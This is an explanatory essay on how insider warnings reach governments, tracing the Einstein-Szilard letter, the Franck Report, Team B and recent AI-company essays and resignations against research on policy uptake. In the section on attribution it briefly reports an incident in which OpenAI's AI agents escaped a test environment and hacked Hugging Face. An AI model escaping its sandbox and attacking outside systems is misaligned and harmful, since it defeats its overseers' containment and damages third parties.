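# How Long-Form Insider Warnings Reach Governments, from the Atomic Bomb to AI

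## What an insider warning is and how to judge its effect

An insider warning is a document in which people with first-hand technical knowledge urge a government to act on a danger or an opportunity it has not yet dealt with. In the best-known example, Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939, drafted with fellow physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. Since then, weapons scientists, intelligence panels, programmers and, in the 2020s, employees and chief executives of AI companies have written to governments or published long essays with officials in mind.

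A single warning can meet with uptake, distortion, backlash, or all three. Uptake means that officials act on the document, change their thinking because of it, or cite it to support something they had already decided. Distortion means that someone changes the evidence or the request before it reaches the people who act. Backlash means that readers turn against the warning or its authors.

### The definition and its neighbours

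An insider warning has to be a text, so that a historian can compare what the authors wanted with what the government did. The authors have to know the technology from their own work, and they have to request something from a government. A finding alone is not enough. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) made this point about warnings of war and mass atrocity, separating signs and indications from warnings. For example, a strange instrument reading is a sign, which becomes part of a warning when somebody writes to a minister about it.

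*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) describes warnings as a variable mix of knowledge, relevance and action claims. Roughly, these cover what is happening, why it matters to the reader, and what the reader should do. Insiders have an advantage on knowledge, but they may have no more authority than anyone else on relevance and action. For example, a physicist can understand how uranium splits without knowing what a president should do about it.

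Whistleblowing is the concept closest to an insider warning. Under the usual definition, which Janet Near and Marcia Miceli wrote in 1985, whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to somebody who may be able to act. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* gives both this definition and a narrower one, which also requires that the information be non-public and that the member release it outside normal channels, as a moral protest. Both definitions require wrongdoing, but an insider warning does not. Szilard, for example, was not accusing his employer of anything in 1939. The categories overlap when the danger is the employer's own conduct, as it often is with AI.

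A leaker releases material without permission and may not request anything. Many insider warnings contain no secrets, and others are entirely secret but involve no leak. For example, the Chicago atomic scientists who wrote the Franck Report in June 1945 meant it for the Secretary of War and took it to Washington rather than to a newspaper.

Intelligence services routinely warn governments. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) drew seven principles of warning from the intelligence literature and consultations with practitioners. According to three of them, a warning is an explicit communication, must leave decision-makers time to act, and seeks to persuade. The Einstein letter would meet all three, but it was not part of a standing arrangement for warning. Proctor describes warning as a continuing mission that runs from surveying all threats to telling the people with the authority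 and responsibility to act. An analyst in that system has a reader waiting, whereas a physicist or an AI researcher usually has to find one. Meyer and colleagues divide warnings into "inside-up" ones, from analysts and diplomats, and "outside-in" ones, from charities and the news media. Insider warnings fit neither group well, because the people who write them work on the technology, mostly outside government.

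Commissioned advice answers a question that an official has already asked, while an insider giving a warning usually has to show first that there is a question. Lobbying is harder to distinguish from an insider warning. A lobbyist presses the interest of a client or employer, but often has real expertise and may sincerely believe that the danger is real. A reader can't be sure from the text alone which of the two it is, but it helps to ask who gains if the government grants the request.

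### Three borderline cases

In 1976 the CIA gave Team B, a panel of outside experts, its secret data on Soviet forces and asked for a competing assessment. The panel's members had not gathered the data, and their work was formally commissioned advice. They still count as insiders, though narrowly, because they had the official analysts' evidence and used the commission to warn of a danger they thought the government underrated.

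Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable AI models). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026, he concedes that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines and that the risks may never materialise, then calls for voluntary steps by companies and binding action by governments. Few people know the technology better or have a larger financial stake in it. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 for a share listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Rules that bind every company can weigh more heavily on small rivals than on a large incumbent, so his call for them resembles lobbying. The essay still counts as an insider warning because the definition does not include motive. His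 commercial interest matters later, as a reason to want corroboration, meaning confirmation from other people with access to the same facts.

The third case is barely long-form. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on the social platform X. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower in its headline. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who rejected the label because Coxon had revealed no non-public information about company practices. Forlini complains that Coxon proposed no legislation and aimed his main appeal at fellow researchers. This slightly overstates the case, because the sixth post, quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, says a remedy might require a temporary ban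 on improving model capabilities. Probably only governments could enforce such a ban, so the thread does contain a request, though it is half-formed and addressed to no one. The thread fits the definition only weakly, but comparing it with the long essays offers some check on whether length affects the result.

In all these cases, being an insider also has limits. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but rejects the thread's forecast of extinction by 2030, which he considers outside Coxon's competence.

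### Uptake, distortion and backlash

The terms for uptake come from studies of how officials use research. Scholars commonly credit the division into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use to Carol Weiss, often citing a 1979 paper, but the attribution is loose. AcaWiki's summary of that paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists seven meanings of "use". Walker, Vick and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, credit a later scholar, Pelz, with coining "conceptual use" and designating the other two types. The three-part division also loses some of Weiss's detail, because "symbolic" covers both political use (supporting a side that has already made up its mind) and tactical use (for instance, an agency pointing to research to deflect criticism), which she kept separate. But three types are easier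 to apply to an old file of letters than seven.

Suppose engineers who build control systems for dams write to warn their energy ministry that one common model lets a stranger open a dam's floodgates over the internet. They ask for a recall.

- Instrumental uptake: the ministry orders operators to take the controllers offline, and the order cites the letter.
- Conceptual uptake: no order follows, but officials who used to file dams under flooding begin to treat them as a computer-security problem, and years later this shapes what they fund.
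- Symbolic uptake: the minister, who decided last spring to merge two inspectorates, reads the letter aloud in parliament to justify the merger.

The ministry does not grant the recall in any of these cases. A government can take up a warning without agreeing to its request, so a fair account has to record both what the government took up and whether it agreed.

Orders, budget lines and newly created posts are evidence of instrumental uptake if something links them to the document. *Looking for interaction*, a survey of Dutch local health officials, measured this by asking whether research results had led to new policy actions or ended existing ones. It measured conceptual uptake by asking about better understanding and new long-term ideas. When the officials are dead, historians look instead for new terms and categories in minutes, diaries and planning papers. A decision that predates the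 warning is evidence of symbolic uptake. Conceptual and symbolic uptake are hard to tell apart, because an official who changed her mind and one who only found a useful quotation can leave similar records. Walker and colleagues report one theorist's conclusion that the two are too hard to separate without measuring what people think.

Distortion is a change in the evidence or the request between what the insiders knew or asked for and what the government received or acted on. The engineers might know that the attack works only where an operator has kept the factory password. If the minister's briefing says that hackers can open the nation's dams, somebody has distorted the evidence. If the request for a recall has become a request for a "review", somebody has distorted the request. Authors can overstate their own findings. A courier, the person who brings the warning to a decision-maker and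 explains it, can embellish it. A gatekeeper, the official or adviser who decides whether it goes further up and with what comment, can soften it. To show distortion, a historian needs the original data or draft, and also the summary, covering note or minute that records what the decision-maker saw. Every summary leaves something out, so a change counts as distortion only if the new wording alters what the evidence supports or what the authors wanted.

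Backlash is a reaction against the warning or its authors, such as ridicule, suspicion, punishment or a policy opposite to the one they requested. Reprisals such as dismissals, withdrawn security clearances and investigations leave the clearest traces, and ridicule can be found in newspapers. An opposite policy counts only if there is some sign that officials adopted it in reaction to the warning, since they may have wanted it all along. Disagreement with a warning on its merits is criticism, not backlash. Marcus's article criticizes the extinction forecast, which he thinks is absurd, but it also defends Coxon against backlash in the form of false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and a thread that portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

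### Being heeded and being right

Whether officials heeded a warning is a question about officials. Whether it was correct is a question about the world. The answers combine in four ways, which the dams can illustrate again:

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Heeded | The ministry disconnects the controllers and thwarts an attack | The ministry disconnects controllers that nobody could have broken into |
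| Not heeded | The gates open and a valley floods | Nothing happens, and people forget the letter |

In both cases where the warning is heeded, the public sees the valley stay dry. This causes the preparedness paradox, in which precautions that work look unnecessary because the harm never occurs. Telling the two cases apart requires technical evidence about the controllers, since a year without harm is consistent with both.

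People also remember the ignored warnings that proved correct and forget the mistaken ones, so a collection of well-known warnings will make insiders look more reliable than they are. In his endorsement of *Warning about War*, the 2019 book by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch observed that critics often treat wars and disasters as predictable and blame politicians for inaction, with little attention to hindsight bias. It is fairer to judge officials by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, Christoph Meyer suggests one standard, that decision-makers can be held accountable for rejecting claims from trustworthy and authoritative sources.

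Whether a warning was right is even harder to judge when it gives a probability. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), backed Coxon with a personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove that estimate wrong. A person can also be right about a danger but wrong about the remedy, and that mistake can matter more because officials act on remedies.

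### Whether it would have happened anyway

The effect of a warning is the difference between what the government did and what it would have done without the warning. Nobody can observe what it would have done, and this attribution problem affects nearly every claim that a letter or essay "led to" a policy.

Sometimes the action that follows a warning was already under way. Senator Bernie Sanders, as paddo points out, was drafting his bill to pause AI development before Coxon's thread appeared, so the thread can't be credited with the bill. In other cases the warning and the action have a common cause. Forlini attributes the thread's reach partly to alarm over a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An official who took up AI safety that September may have been reacting to the hack, to Coxon or to both.

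A few checks help show whether a warning affected a decision. If the decision came before the warning, the warning's effect was at most symbolic. If an order repeats an odd phrase, a particular number or an unusual remedy from the document, the document probably had some influence on it. It also helps to know who else was pressing for the same thing, and what similar governments did without a similar warning. Often the most these checks can show is that a warning brought forward something that would have happened later anyway. For a weapon or a fast-moving technology, a year's difference may matter a lot.

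Citations and memoirs deserve less trust than they usually get. An official who quotes a warning may be using it symbolically, and authors like to remember their own letter as the turning point. But a file with no trace of a warning is also weak evidence that nobody took it in. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh insights on measuring research use* repeats Weiss's view that some contributions of research may "not be visible to the naked eye".

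### The main cases

Two of the entries below fit the definition only loosely. Peter de Jager wrote about the year-2000 computer bug for the managers who would have to fix it, and Ian Hogarth knew AI companies mainly as an investor.

| Date | Authors and document | Approximate length | Intended reader | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein, with Leo Szilard: letter | 2 pages | President Roosevelt | Keep in contact with the physicists, secure uranium ore, speed up experiments |
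| June 1945 | James Franck and six colleagues: Franck Report | Several thousand words | Secretary of War Henry Stimson | Demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground before any military use; seek international control |
| July 1945 | Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers: petition | 1–2 pages | President Truman | Do not use the bomb unless Japan has refused published surrender terms |
| December 1976 | Team B, chaired by Richard Pipes: report | About 50 pages | Director of Central Intelligence George Bush | Judge Soviet aims as well as Soviet weapons |
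| September 1993 | Peter de Jager: "Doomsday 2000" | Magazine article | Computing managers | Start finding and repairing two-digit dates |
| April 2023 | Ian Hogarth: "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" | Long newspaper essay | Governments and the public | Slow the race between companies; put the riskiest research under government control |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner: "Situational Awareness" | About 165 pages | US national-security officials and the AI industry | Secure the laboratories; prepare a government-led AI project |
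| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors: "AI 2027" | About 70 pages | Policymakers and the public | No single request; debate where the AI race leads |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei: "The Adolescence of Technology" | About 20,000 words | Policymakers and the public | Transparency laws for AI companies; limits on chip exports |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon: resignation thread | Seven posts | AI researchers and the public | Call for different conditions; perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
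| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei: "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Essay | Policymakers, the industry and the public | Pace AI development without halting training |

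## What research says makes officials act on advice

Explanations of why officials act on some advice and ignore the rest fall into four groups, depending on whether they stress the messenger, the message, the recipient or the timing. The evidence for them is uneven. Case studies of wars and disasters cover situations more like those in which insiders give warnings, but they can't isolate causes. Field studies of local government come closer to isolating causes, but they concern tax reminders and utility bills.

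### Four rival explanations

Suppose the energy ministry ignored the engineers' letter about the floodgates. Each group of explanations implies a different change that would have led the ministry to act on the letter.

If the messenger matters most, the ministry would have acted on the same text from someone who was better known, had better access to the minister's office or had more of the minister's trust. Unknown authors without connections should then do badly however well they write. If the message matters most, the same engineers could have succeeded with a better letter, for example one that was more specific, offered stronger evidence, took less time to read or asked for something the ministry could easily do.

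If the recipient matters most, rewriting the letter would not have helped, but a different minister might have acted on the same words. Perhaps acting would have cost too much or conflicted with what the minister already wanted, or junior officials softened the letter before the minister saw it. If timing matters most, the same minister would have acted on the letter had it arrived a month after a dam failed.

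These explanations can all be partly true, which makes them hard to test against history. When a famous scientist writes to a president just as a war begins, we can't tell from the outcome whether the scientist's standing or the timing made the difference.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known account of timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, in the 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Between 1976 and 1979 Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health or transport. Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects became prominent in Washington while others, apparently just as important, did not. The account goes roughly like this:

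1. Officials live with many bad conditions and treat only some of them as problems to solve. A condition becomes a problem when a statistic worsens, an existing programme visibly fails, or a crash or disaster draws attention to it.
2. Meanwhile, specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices work on proposals, often years before any leader wants them. The proposals that survive look technically workable, fit the specialists' values and have a tolerable cost.
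3. Politics moves separately from both. Elections, changes of staff, public mood and organised pressure alter what leaders are willing to take on.
4. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes leaders look for something to do. Some windows follow a timetable, such as the expiry of a law, while others follow an accident.
5. Somebody then joins the problem, the proposal and the politics together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They have usually had their proposal ready for a long time, and they present it as the answer to the problem of the day.
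6. The window closes, often quickly. Leaders may feel that they have dealt with the matter, or try and give up. The event may leave the news, or the officials who cared may change jobs.

On this account, a warning mainly identifies a problem. Unless it includes a detailed proposal, or someone else has one ready, the window for action may close before officials have anything to adopt. The account also implies that officials may still act on a warning they neglected at first, because an accident can send them back to a document they filed years before.

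Kingdon was explaining how subjects get onto the agenda, but governments often discuss subjects without acting on them. His cases were also domestic and mostly public, whereas a secret letter to a president passes through far fewer hands. The biggest difficulty is that a historian can nearly always find a window in hindsight for a policy that went through. To test the idea, the historian has to identify windows by something other than the action, such as an election or an accident, and count the ones in which the government didn't act.

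### Warnings as persuasion

Meyer, De Franco and Otto first asked whether warnings of war had persuaded anybody, whereas most earlier writing on unheeded warnings had asked why leaders lacked the will to respond. They studied four conflicts in depth (Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014) and compared the US, the UK, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In their approach, a recipient has to notice a warning, accept it, give it priority over other business and then react, and the warning can fail at any of these stages.

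The Rwandan genocide had become the standard example of plentiful early warnings that leaders chose to ignore. According to the book's chapter on the genocide, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), most of the sources that scholars had cited contained no warning. In the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue that researchers across the field had over-counted warnings, and that analysts had often hedged their warnings heavily or buried them in routine reports.

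When a warning did persuade, the source seemed to matter most. *More About Foresight*, King's College London's 2011 summary of the team's findings, ranks first senior officials who had recently been in the country and whom the recipient saw as one of their own, with a similar ideology and some personal connection. Next came articles in quality newspapers by journalists with a record on the subject, then groups such as the International Crisis Group. Good content could add to a warning's impact, but only warnings from certain sources had a chance of being noticed at all.

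In 2019, Meyer and colleagues offered a broader explanation with six main factors: how hard the conflict was to diagnose, how much the recipients had at stake politically in the country, how able and credible the warners inside government were, how engaged a few capable outsiders were, how crowded the agenda was, and the direction of existing policy. Two of these factors concern the messengers, and none concerns how the warning was written.

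The book's chapter on Darfur, *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019), follows two warners in a case where the warning succeeded: Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the senior UN official in Sudan. Their impact varied over time and between organisations. The chapter concludes that a warner's ability and credibility are necessary, but not always sufficient, to get a warning noticed and accepted. It helped that the recipients were already receptive. Success may also depend on trying repeatedly, looking for other channels and taking some career risks. Kapila, for example, spoke out on BBC radio in 2004 (Meyer, 2020, *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*).

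The team advises warners to propose actions, but not in every case. Meyer urges them to state the likelihood, timing and scale of the harm and to offer options that a leader can act on today. A COVID-19 model from Imperial College London seemed to resonate partly because it showed how deaths might develop under each policy being discussed. Florence Gaub (2021), a research director at the NATO Defense College, complains that earlier pandemic warnings did not specify how lethal or transmissible the disease would be, or roughly when it would come. But the Meyer team had found that many charities damaged their reputation for good analysis by making recommendations that officials thought unrealistic. According to King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union*, the team wrote a briefing advising charities on when to leave recommendations out.

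Meyer acknowledges the dilemma, which the pandemic illustrates. British officials at first found a lockdown like those in China and Italy inconceivable, so they did not examine the option in depth. But the government imposed one in March 2020, so anyone who had asked in February only for what looked feasible would have asked for too little.

The choice of cases limits these findings. The chapter *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019) describes a "best-case design", in which all six governments and organisations had already committed to preventing conflict. A failure there is informative because persuasion should be harder elsewhere, but a success may not carry over to a government with no such commitment. War or mass killing also followed in all four conflicts, so the sample contains no false alarms and the study can't show whether persuasive warnings are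 more likely to be true.

Meyer has since put more weight on the recipient. The article *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, published after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, argues that the quality of analysis matters, but leaders' willingness to use it matters more. Leaders may lack the money or political capital to fix a weakness that a forecast exposes, and bureaucracies find ways to keep such forecasts hidden. The article is about strategic forecasting in general, so it doesn't directly overturn Meyer's earlier ranking of sources, but it makes a theory based only on the messenger harder to defend.

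### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy wrote *Warnings* (2017) to help leaders recognise the experts they should listen to. Garber (2017), reviewing the book for the US National Defense University, describes its subjects as respected experts who predict dire consequences unless somebody takes specific actions. Clarke and Eddy call a failed warning of this kind a "Cassandra event", after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. According to Big Think's summary, their template has four parts: the warner, the decision-makers, the predicted event and the critics.

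The book gives a checklist for each part. The warner should be a proven technical expert who reasons from data, and is often anxious or hard to get along with. Decision-makers may lack the technical background to follow the argument, assume the matter is somebody else's job, or settle for a token response. The event may sound outlandish. Critics may have built their careers on the opposite view, or may agree the danger is real but insist it can wait.

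In a public talk reported by MIT News, Clarke singled out two obstacles. A decision-maker who hears an alarm asks "Who else believes you?", and an expert who is early usually has few colleagues to point to. The other is "first occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss a disaster because it has never happened. Clarke added that real Cassandras invite other experts to prove them wrong, and nobody can. This test is reasonable when the data bear directly on the danger, but much weaker for an event without precedent, where a mistaken forecast can be just as hard to disprove as a correct one.

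The historical half of the book covers seven warnings, all of them accurate and unheeded according to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017). Because officials ignored all seven, the sample can't show what makes officials listen. It also can't show how to spot a correct warning, because it has no mistaken ones for comparison. Even if nine in ten of the ignored prophets were data-driven experts, that trait wouldn't help an official decide whom to believe if nine in ten mistaken prophets were too. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes a related complaint, that the authors are better than average at picking warnings to investigate but don't convincingly explain how they do it.

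The book then applies the template to possible future disasters, including powerful AI. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke writes that those case studies suggest we are ignoring experts who are "very likely to be right". Seven past warnings chosen because they proved correct can't support a probability like that. The checklist is probably most useful as a list of bad reasons for dismissing someone.

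A more recent casebook on intelligence warnings covers successes as well as failures. *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (June 2025), a review of the book in a CIA journal, highlights the book's advice to state warnings directly and in dedicated documents, not embed them in routine reports. This agrees with what Meyer's team found. However, the book's chapters average only about 14 pages, so none of them examines its case in much detail.

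### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Random assignment can separate the effect of advice from everything else going on at the time, which case studies can't do. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains and represents local governments. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at its late-2016 convention to a 45-minute session. A local instructor presented trials showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a short printed brief. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

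Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81 percent of them. In the control group, 31.7 percent used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 and a plausible range of about zero to 21 points. Because mayors chose whether to attend, the researchers used the random invitation to estimate the effect of attendance. Across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the average gain was only about 4 points.

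In a companion experiment on beliefs, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores, then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved about a third of the way from their guess to the study's result, and about a quarter did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory suggests they should. One study had nearly 11 times the sample of another, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight.

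So elected leaders can learn from evidence, and some act on it. But these mayors had a trusted host and a cheap remedy, and they already wanted more revenue. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked equally well, so the experiment is better support for giving officials advice than for giving them evidence.

### Which tested policies US cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied governments that already had the evidence. From 2015 to 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to official messages, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design the changes and cleared legal and political objections beforehand. Starting in March 2021, the researchers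 contacted every department to ask what it had done since.

The cities had adopted the tested change in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 25 percent of the changes that had no effect or made things worse, 25 percent of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30 percent of those with a clear positive effect. Adoption was higher for changes with larger effects, rising from 17 percent in the bottom third to 38 percent in the top third, but this could be chance.

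Cities were more likely to adopt a message if they had already been sending a version of it before the trial. They kept the improved version in 14 of 21 such cases, but kept a new message introduced by the trial in only 6 of 52. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the researchers and officials who tried to forecast it had expected 11 on average. The new messages that cities dropped included two that had improved results by more than 20 points.

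DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. When a department already sends a letter, somebody only has to change the words, but a new letter needs staff, time and someone responsible for it. Evidence still seemed to help once a city was going to send something. In six trials the city adopted one of several tested versions, and in five of those it picked the most effective. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt more successful changes, priority from leaders ranked near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

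Nobody randomly assigned the existing letters, so something else could explain part of the gap. Departments that already sent a letter may have believed in it more. The gap remained in comparisons within the same city and after controlling for the type of policy, so a simple difference between good and bad city governments is unlikely to explain it. Conditions were also favorable, since the cities had volunteered and the changes cost little.

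### Dangers without precedent

None of this research is about a danger that has never occurred, such as an atomic bomb in 1939. The mayors could look at trials of letters that other governments had sent, but an insider who warns of something new has to rely on a laboratory result, a demonstration or a chain of reasoning. The Brazilian results suggest that officials will shift their beliefs somewhat if they trust the source. The results are much weaker evidence of whether officials will act, because a remedy for a new danger may be expensive, unpopular or untested.

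The US results suggest that a government will more readily extend an existing programme or committee than build a new one. This seems likely to hold for much of what insiders request. But the cities mostly dropped their new letters because no leader made them a priority, and a frightening warning might get a leader's attention. A president who takes a personal interest can set up a new body quickly, so inertia in a city finance department may be a poor guide to how national leaders will respond.

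Wars and epidemics recur, so officials can judge a warning by comparing it with earlier cases, though the comparison can mislead them. Meyer notes that European plans assumed an influenza epidemic, and that many people remembered accusations that Britain had overreacted to swine flu in 2009, while leaders in many Asian countries had more dangerous viruses in mind. When a danger has no precedent, every comparison is questionable, and the choice of comparison may strongly influence whether officials are persuaded. No one can have a record of correct forecasts about such an event either, so officials probably rely on a reputation the warner earned for something else.

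Kingdon's account has a related gap, because a disaster that has never happened can't open a policy window. A lesser accident, a rival's progress or a change of government has to open it instead. Clarke, who calls the problem "first occurrence syndrome", predicts that most warnings of unprecedented disasters will fail. He may be right, but a book of ignored warnings can't show whether warnings about new dangers fail more often than warnings about familiar ones.

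### Predictions for the cases

The predictions below compare warnings that are otherwise similar. They are about how officials respond to a warning, not whether the warning is correct. The prediction about length has the weakest support, because both field studies used short documents and neither varied the length.

- Standing: a famous name gets a warning read, but does not get its request granted without help from something else on this list.
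- Access: a warning that a courier explains in person goes further than one that officials receive by post or find in print.
- Trust: officials act more often on people they know and whose outlook they share, and backlash falls more often on authors they suspect of bias or self-interest.
- Specificity: a warning that states how likely, how large and how soon gets more uptake than a vague one.
- Evidence: stronger evidence changes what officials believe more than what they do, unless they have already decided to do something.
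- Length: a longer document gets no more uptake than a short one, and suffers more distortion because officials rely on summaries.
- Request: officials grant requests to extend something the government already does more often than requests to start something new or to stop.
- Existing goals: a warning that helps officials get what they already want leads to action, while one that opposes their goals gets symbolic uptake at best.
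- Cost: officials grant the cheap part of a request first, and often stop there.
- Hierarchy: the more offices a warning passes through, the more its evidence or request changes.
- Windows and shocks: the same request does better just after an accident or a change of leadership than it did before.

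## How the Einstein–Szilard letter led to a bomb programme

The Einstein–Szilard letter had most of the advantages a warning can have: a famous signature, a courier who was the president's friend, a modest request and a war that had just begun. Roosevelt set up a committee within days. But the committee's first payment was $6,000, and the government took two years to decide to investigate seriously whether a bomb could be built. That decision owed more to a warning that two refugee physicists wrote in England in 1940.

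### A letter meant for the Belgians

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. This process, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The discovery, made by German chemists in Berlin, alarmed Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled to the United States.

Others had approached the US government before Szilard's circle did. In March George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet its representatives. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, the Navy expressed interest, asked to be told of any progress, and did nothing more.

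That summer Szilard was focused on Belgium rather than Washington. He wanted to warn the Belgian government against selling uranium ore to Germany, because the Belgian Congo was the most important source. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so in July Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see him at his summer cottage on Long Island. According to the historian Michael Stoff in *The “Einstein Letter”*, Szilard first had to explain the chain reaction to Einstein, who replied, "I never thought of that." Einstein would not write to the queen, but he dictated a letter in German addressed to a Belgian official. Stoff thinks it was for a cabinet minister, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) names the ambassador as the recipient.

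Within days Szilard spoke to Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who had advised Roosevelt for years. Sachs suggested writing to the president as well, and promised to deliver the letter in person. Szilard reworked the Belgian draft and visited Einstein again on 30 July, with Edward Teller driving. After more discussion with Sachs, Szilard had a short version and a long one. Einstein chose the long one, dated 2 August, and Szilard sent it to Sachs on 15 August.

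Szilard supplied the physics and most of the effort behind the letter, while Einstein dictated the first version and chose the final one. The drafts support a view of Einstein's role that falls between two accounts. People sometimes describe him as only the signatory, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes the view that he was deeply involved in writing and revising the letter and in deciding how to get it to Roosevelt.

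### What Einstein asked for

Einstein (1939) stated how sure he was of each claim in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*. He thought it almost certain that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction in "a large mass of uranium". He considered bombs conceivable, "though much less certain". He wrote that one bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the port and some of the surrounding territory, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

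Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose somebody he trusted, perhaps without an official post, to stay in contact with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed and recommend action, especially on securing uranium ore. He would also speed up the experiments in university laboratories by finding private donors and perhaps by getting industrial laboratories to lend their equipment.

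Einstein mentioned Germany only in the letter's last paragraph. He had heard that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. He added that the son of a senior German official was attached to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American uranium work.

Einstein did not ask for a bomb programme or public money, although later retellings often include both requests. In Time magazine's account, for instance, he urged the United States to "begin work on its own atomic weapons".

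### Sachs and Roosevelt

Sachs thought public figures were given so much to read that they no longer took it in, so he wanted the president to hear the material instead. He also believed no scientist could persuade Roosevelt. He therefore waited for a proper meeting, but after Germany invaded Poland on 1 September he couldn't get one for weeks. Szilard grew impatient and considered finding another messenger.

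Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October, ten weeks after the date on the letter. Accounts differ on what Roosevelt heard. The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* says Sachs read Einstein's letter aloud and added comments on the German danger. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's history, says Sachs read from his own covering letter and summarised Einstein's main points. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also says Roosevelt got a summary, and adds that Sachs began with nuclear power and medicine before turning to bombs.

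In the museum's version, Roosevelt then said, "Alex, what you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." Sachs agreed, and Roosevelt told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action. In Gosling's version, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning.

By the time the warning reached the White House, its emphasis had changed. The letter was mostly about physics and ore, with a closing paragraph on Germany, but the question had become how to stop the Nazis. This came close to distorting the message but probably didn't, since Germany was what had worried Szilard from the start. A courier can help a warning by knowing which part of it the recipient will care about, as Sachs did with Roosevelt.

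Roosevelt replied to Einstein on 19 October 1939 that he had convened a board "to thoroughly investigate the possibilities of your suggestion" (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). Its members were Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. This Uranium Committee first met two days later, and Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Sachs attended. Smyth reports that a memorandum by Szilard more or less set the terms of the discussion.

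On 1 November the committee recommended that the government buy 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. It told Roosevelt that an explosive reaction might provide bombs far more destructive than any then known. Watson reported that the president had read the report and "wished to keep it on file", according to the museum's *Early Government Support* (2014). On 20 February 1940, Briggs recorded the first transfer of money, $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials.

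| What Einstein suggested | What happened by the end of 1940 |
|---|---|
| A trusted person, perhaps unofficial, to link the administration with the physicists | A committee of three officials, with Sachs cooperating |
| Keep departments informed and recommend action | A report in November 1939, which Roosevelt filed |
| Secure a supply of uranium ore | Sachs approached the Belgian mining company in mid-1940 |
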